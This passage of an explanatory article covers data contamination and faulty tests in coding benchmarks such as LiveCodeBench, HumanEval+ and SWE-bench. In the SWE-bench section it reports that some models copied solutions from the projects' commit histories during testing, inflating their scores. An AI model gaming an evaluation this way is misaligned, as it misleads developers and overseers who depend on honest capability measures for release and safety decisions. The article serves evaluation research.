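They present it mainly as a warning that post-cutoff drops depend on how the questions are made, and they found the same dependence outside coding. They generated 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers, and eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher on questions from after their cutoffs. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the abstracts of such papers, scores mostly dropped after the cutoff, usually by a few points. Rewording the questions did not always remove the drop. On questions about dated news events, it reduced GPT-4o mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0.

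An experiment that traced answers to training documents suggests why the type of question matters. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one generated question about each. They placed the papers among 10,000 training documents and used influence functions, which estimate how much each document affects the probability of a given answer. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time and was always in the top three. For the generated questions, it ranked first 17.5% of the time and was in the top three for a quarter of them.

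Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the fill-in-the-blank questions copy sentences from the papers. But OLMo 2 had trained on all of these papers, and its results on most of the generated questions still showed little sign of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore caution that a model can be contaminated even if its performance doesn't drop.

### What can a smooth curve show?

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for a drop in the scores of six newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their benchmark, *InteractBench*, has 322 interactive problems, a type that LiveCodeBench filters out, in which a program must query the grader for information it needs. More than two-thirds come from Codeforces, and the rest from AtCoder and two international programming competitions. For each year, Li and colleagues averaged each model's scores on all the problems from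 that year onwards. The averages changed gradually for all six models, with no sudden fall.

Averaging over all problems from a given date onwards would blur any sudden fall. For example, if a model solved 60% of the problems from every year up to 2024 and 40% of those from 2025, with equal numbers of problems each year, its average would be 56% for problems from 2021 onwards, 55% from 2022, 53% from 2023, 50% from 2024 and 40% from 2025. The 20-point fall would look like a slope that steepens towards the end, where the averages cover the fewest problems and chance affects them most.

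Li and colleagues also divide the problems by calendar year rather than at each model's cutoff, and do not subtract the change in a comparison model. The smooth curves make a very large fall between two years unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against a fall of the size found in GPT-4o. A model that had seen the whole archive up to its last year could produce much the same curve as one that had seen none of it.

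## How did developers and evaluators respond, and what do LiveCodeBench scores mean now?

The best open models trailed the closed ones by much more on LiveCodeBench than on older benchmarks. Jain and colleagues compared LiveCodeBench scores with those on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests per problem. DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 33B was 4.3 points behind GPT-4-Turbo on HumanEval+, but 16.2 points behind on LiveCodeBench problems from September 2023 onwards, after the DeepSeek model's listed cutoff.

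The 16.2 figure does not match the paper's results table, which gives the DeepSeek model 21.8% and two versions of GPT-4-Turbo 36.3% and 41.1%. The gap is therefore 14.5 or 19.3 points, depending on the version. Even the smaller gap is more than three times the one on HumanEval+, so anyone relying on HumanEval+ would have badly misjudged how the two models compared on new contest problems.

### Overfitting to HumanEval

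Jain and colleagues also plotted each model's HumanEval+ score against its score on LiveCodeBench's easy problems, and the models fell into two groups. One group, made up of base models and closed models, scored similarly on both. The other, mostly instruction-tuned versions of open models, did well on HumanEval+ but much worse on LiveCodeBench. For example, the smallest instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder solved 60% of HumanEval+ but only about a quarter of the easy LiveCodeBench problems. It scored higher on HumanEval+ than Command R+, a model roughly 100 times its size, but Command R+ solved 56.6% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems.

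The paper calls this pattern overfitting, meaning that training has made a model better at one benchmark's kind of problem than at programming in general. Overfitting is different from contamination. HumanEval's problems are short and self-contained, so a developer could raise a model's score by training it on many similar exercises, without including any of the test problems. Removing copies of the test problems from the training data would not prevent this.

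Overfitting also seems to have entered at a different stage of training than contamination. The base models scored similarly on the two benchmarks, which suggests that the overfitting came from the instruction-tuning data, whereas DeepSeek's base model already showed the drop on newer LeetCode problems. Instruction tuning also raised the 33B DeepSeek model's LiveCodeBench score by 7 or 8 points.

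However, the plot can't rule out contamination of HumanEval, because copies or rewordings of its problems in the tuning data would raise the HumanEval+ score in the same way.

### A leaderboard with a date slider

The researchers' main remedy was to let anyone choose the time window. Hugging Face's *Introducing the LiveCodeBench Leaderboard* (2024) presents a public ranking with a "scrolling over time" feature, which recalculates scores for the dates the user selects. The leaderboard blurs models it treats as contaminated. The paper shows the leaderboard with windows starting in May and September 2023, and the scores visibly differ. The blurring is only as reliable as the listed cutoff dates, several of which look like defaults.

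Moving the start of the window forward also leaves fewer problems. Jain and colleagues resampled the problems and estimated that using only 349 could shift a score by 1 to 2 points, and they advise against reading much into small differences between models. They proposed collecting problems from more contest sites and adding a private test set, written in the same style, to evaluate models submitted to the leaderboard.

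The published submission process uses only public problems. Developers run the problems themselves and send in the generated programs for review, according to the project's instructions, which Nvidia reproduces in its package of the benchmark. The project's website gives similar instructions, and neither source mentions private problems. A private set would not have been perfectly secure, because testing a closed model means sending the problems to its developer's servers.

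### DeepSeek's next coding model

DeepSeek evaluated its next coding model on LiveCodeBench, using a window that largely avoids the earlier problem. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 43.4% on problems from December 2023 to June 2024. DeepSeek had collected code from public GitHub repositories created before November 2023, a month before the window starts.

The limit covers only part of the training data. The model also trained on web pages about code, for which Zhu and colleagues give no end date. Later, during reinforcement learning, it attempted about 40,000 coding and mathematics problems and learned from feedback on its answers. The coding problems came with test cases, as contest problems do, but Zhu and colleagues say only that the problems came from "various sources". Any contest problems from 2024 among them would fall inside the reported window.

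The newer model's score of 43.4% is about twice the 21.8% that the older DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 33B scored, but the two scores cover problems from different months. That difference is unlikely to double a score, so the newer model is probably much better, though it is uncertain by how much.

### The problem set stopped growing

LiveCodeBench has had six releases, each of which includes all the earlier problems.

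| Release | Latest problems | Total problems | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2024 | 400 | – |
| 2 | May 2024 | 511 | 111 |
| 3 | July 2024 | 612 | 101 |
| 4 | September 2024 | 713 | 101 |
| 5 | January 2025 | 880 | 167 |
| 6 | April 2025 | 1,055 | 175 |

Release 6 was still the newest on July 10, 2026, according to the LiveCodeBench entry on the reference site Systems-Analysis.ru. By then, the most recent problems in that release were more than a year old.

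Models with training cutoffs before LiveCodeBench's newest problems can still get a clean score on it. GPT-5's listed cutoff is September 2024, which leaves about 340 newer problems, and a model with a cutoff at the end of January 2025 would have about 175. GPT-5.5 has none, because its cutoff is December 2025 and every problem had been public for at least seven months by then. Evaluators therefore cannot check its scores for a post-cutoff drop, even with a good comparison model.

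### Scores in 2026

Developers and ranking sites continued to publish LiveCodeBench scores. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks on new models, had Claude Fable 5.1 in first place with 90.52% and Claude Fable 5 in second with 89.78%. If Vals AI used all 1,055 problems, the difference is about eight problems.

Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated, meaning the best models now score too high for it to separate them. The top 50 models are within 7.3 points of each other. GPT-5.5 scored 85.30%, below the 86.61% scored by GPT-5 mini, a much cheaper and older model.

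These high scores don't by themselves indicate contamination. Zhang and Stadie found no clear post-cutoff drop for GPT-5 mini on the same release, so memory of the older problems probably doesn't explain most of its score. The models had become much better at this kind of problem. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released as recently as November 2024 scores only 43.44% in Vals AI's test.

Errors in the benchmark may cause some of the remaining failures. Its maintainers keep a public list of problems that have wrong tests or that accept several valid answers, which the grader cannot handle. A model that solves every problem correctly may therefore still not get a perfect score.

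A low score is still informative, because having seen the problems should only help a model. A high score from a recent model shows that it can write correct programs for these public problems, but is weak evidence that it is better than another model with a similar score.

### What a score must state

Two sites can report different LiveCodeBench scores for what looks like the same model. LLM Stats, which collects published scores, ranks DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max first with 93.5%. On Vals AI's list, the two main DeepSeek V4 entries score about 87.5% and rank thirteenth and fourteenth. The gap could come from differences in the problems used, the settings for how long the model may reason, or the model version.

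Even a single software package can produce several scores under the same name. Nvidia's offers all six releases and two preset windows, July 2024 to January 2025 and August 2024 to February 2025. It also halves the time limit per test from six seconds to three, which could fail a correct but slow program. To interpret a LiveCodeBench score, a reader needs at least the following information:

- **The release and the dates of the problems.** In the project's labels, "release_v5" means all 880 problems up to January 2025, while "v5" means only the 167 added in that update. "Release_latest" changes whenever a new release appears.
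- **The model's training cutoff.** The developer should also say whether the date covers later stages such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which may use newer data.
- **The task.** In the 2024 results, GPT-4o scored 41.9% on code generation, 49.1% on self-repair and 68.9% on test output prediction. On code execution it scored 39.1%, or 91.0% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.
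- **The number of attempts.** Pass@5 is normally higher than pass@1. Some evaluators also generate many programs and submit the one that looks best.

The exact tests and time limits matter less, but they can still decide a close comparison. According to the project's documentation, time limits alone can shift a score by up to half a point.

### Leaked solutions and faulty tests in SWE-bench

Contamination was also one of two faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, the model reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the project's code. It succeeds if the changed code passes the project's tests, which the model cannot see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

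One reason was that models had seen the solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, in up to 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini recalled details of both from little more than the task's identification number.

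Reproducing exact wording is more direct evidence of exposure than a drop in scores, because a model is unlikely to do it by chance. GPT-5 had the correct answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this. The test does not measure how much exposure raised each model's overall score.

The other reason was that some tests rejected correct solutions. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a model could fix the problem properly and still fail. Since OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with, the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower.

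Contamination raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, but the two faults can combine. A model that has seen the original fix may know the function name that an overly strict test requires, so the test measures memory more than programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it used the project's release notes to identify a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for.

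Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where it had found fewer signs of contamination and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation because of broken tasks. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a review by software engineers identified 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a separate audit that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

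Models can pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so if at least 27% of the tasks are broken, models must be passing some of them. Some tests accept incomplete fixes because they check too little. In other cases, a model may have guessed or memorized a requirement that the description leaves out.

Models can also find solutions during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. This copying also inflates scores, but it is not contamination, because the solutions need not have been in the training data. Newer problems would not prevent it if the model could still access their solutions.

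OpenAI says these errors matter because it uses benchmark results to make decisions about safety and model releases, including under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. If a benchmark is flawed, a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release, can rely on a wrong estimate of the model's abilities. If strict tests hide a dangerous ability, a developer might release a model with too few safeguards. Inflated scores could instead lead it to prepare for abilities the model does not have.

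### Newly held contests

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. Another option is to keep using new contest problems, as LiveCodeBench did until 2025. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) takes harder problems from Codeforces and two international competitions, the ICPC for university students and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students. Its creators planned to update it continuously. Olympiad medallists classify the problems and examine the models' failed programs line by line.

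Evaluators can also test a model on a contest that has just ended. The problems of IOI 2026, for example, were new to any model whose training had finished before the contest. This works even if no one maintains an archive, but the model must not have web access, since solutions soon appear online. The human contestants' results also indicate roughly how hard the problems were.

The main drawback is that an IOI has only six problems, so solving one more raises a model's success rate by about 17 percentage points. A strong result is good evidence that a model can solve difficult problems it has not seen, but a single contest is too small to rank models of similar ability.
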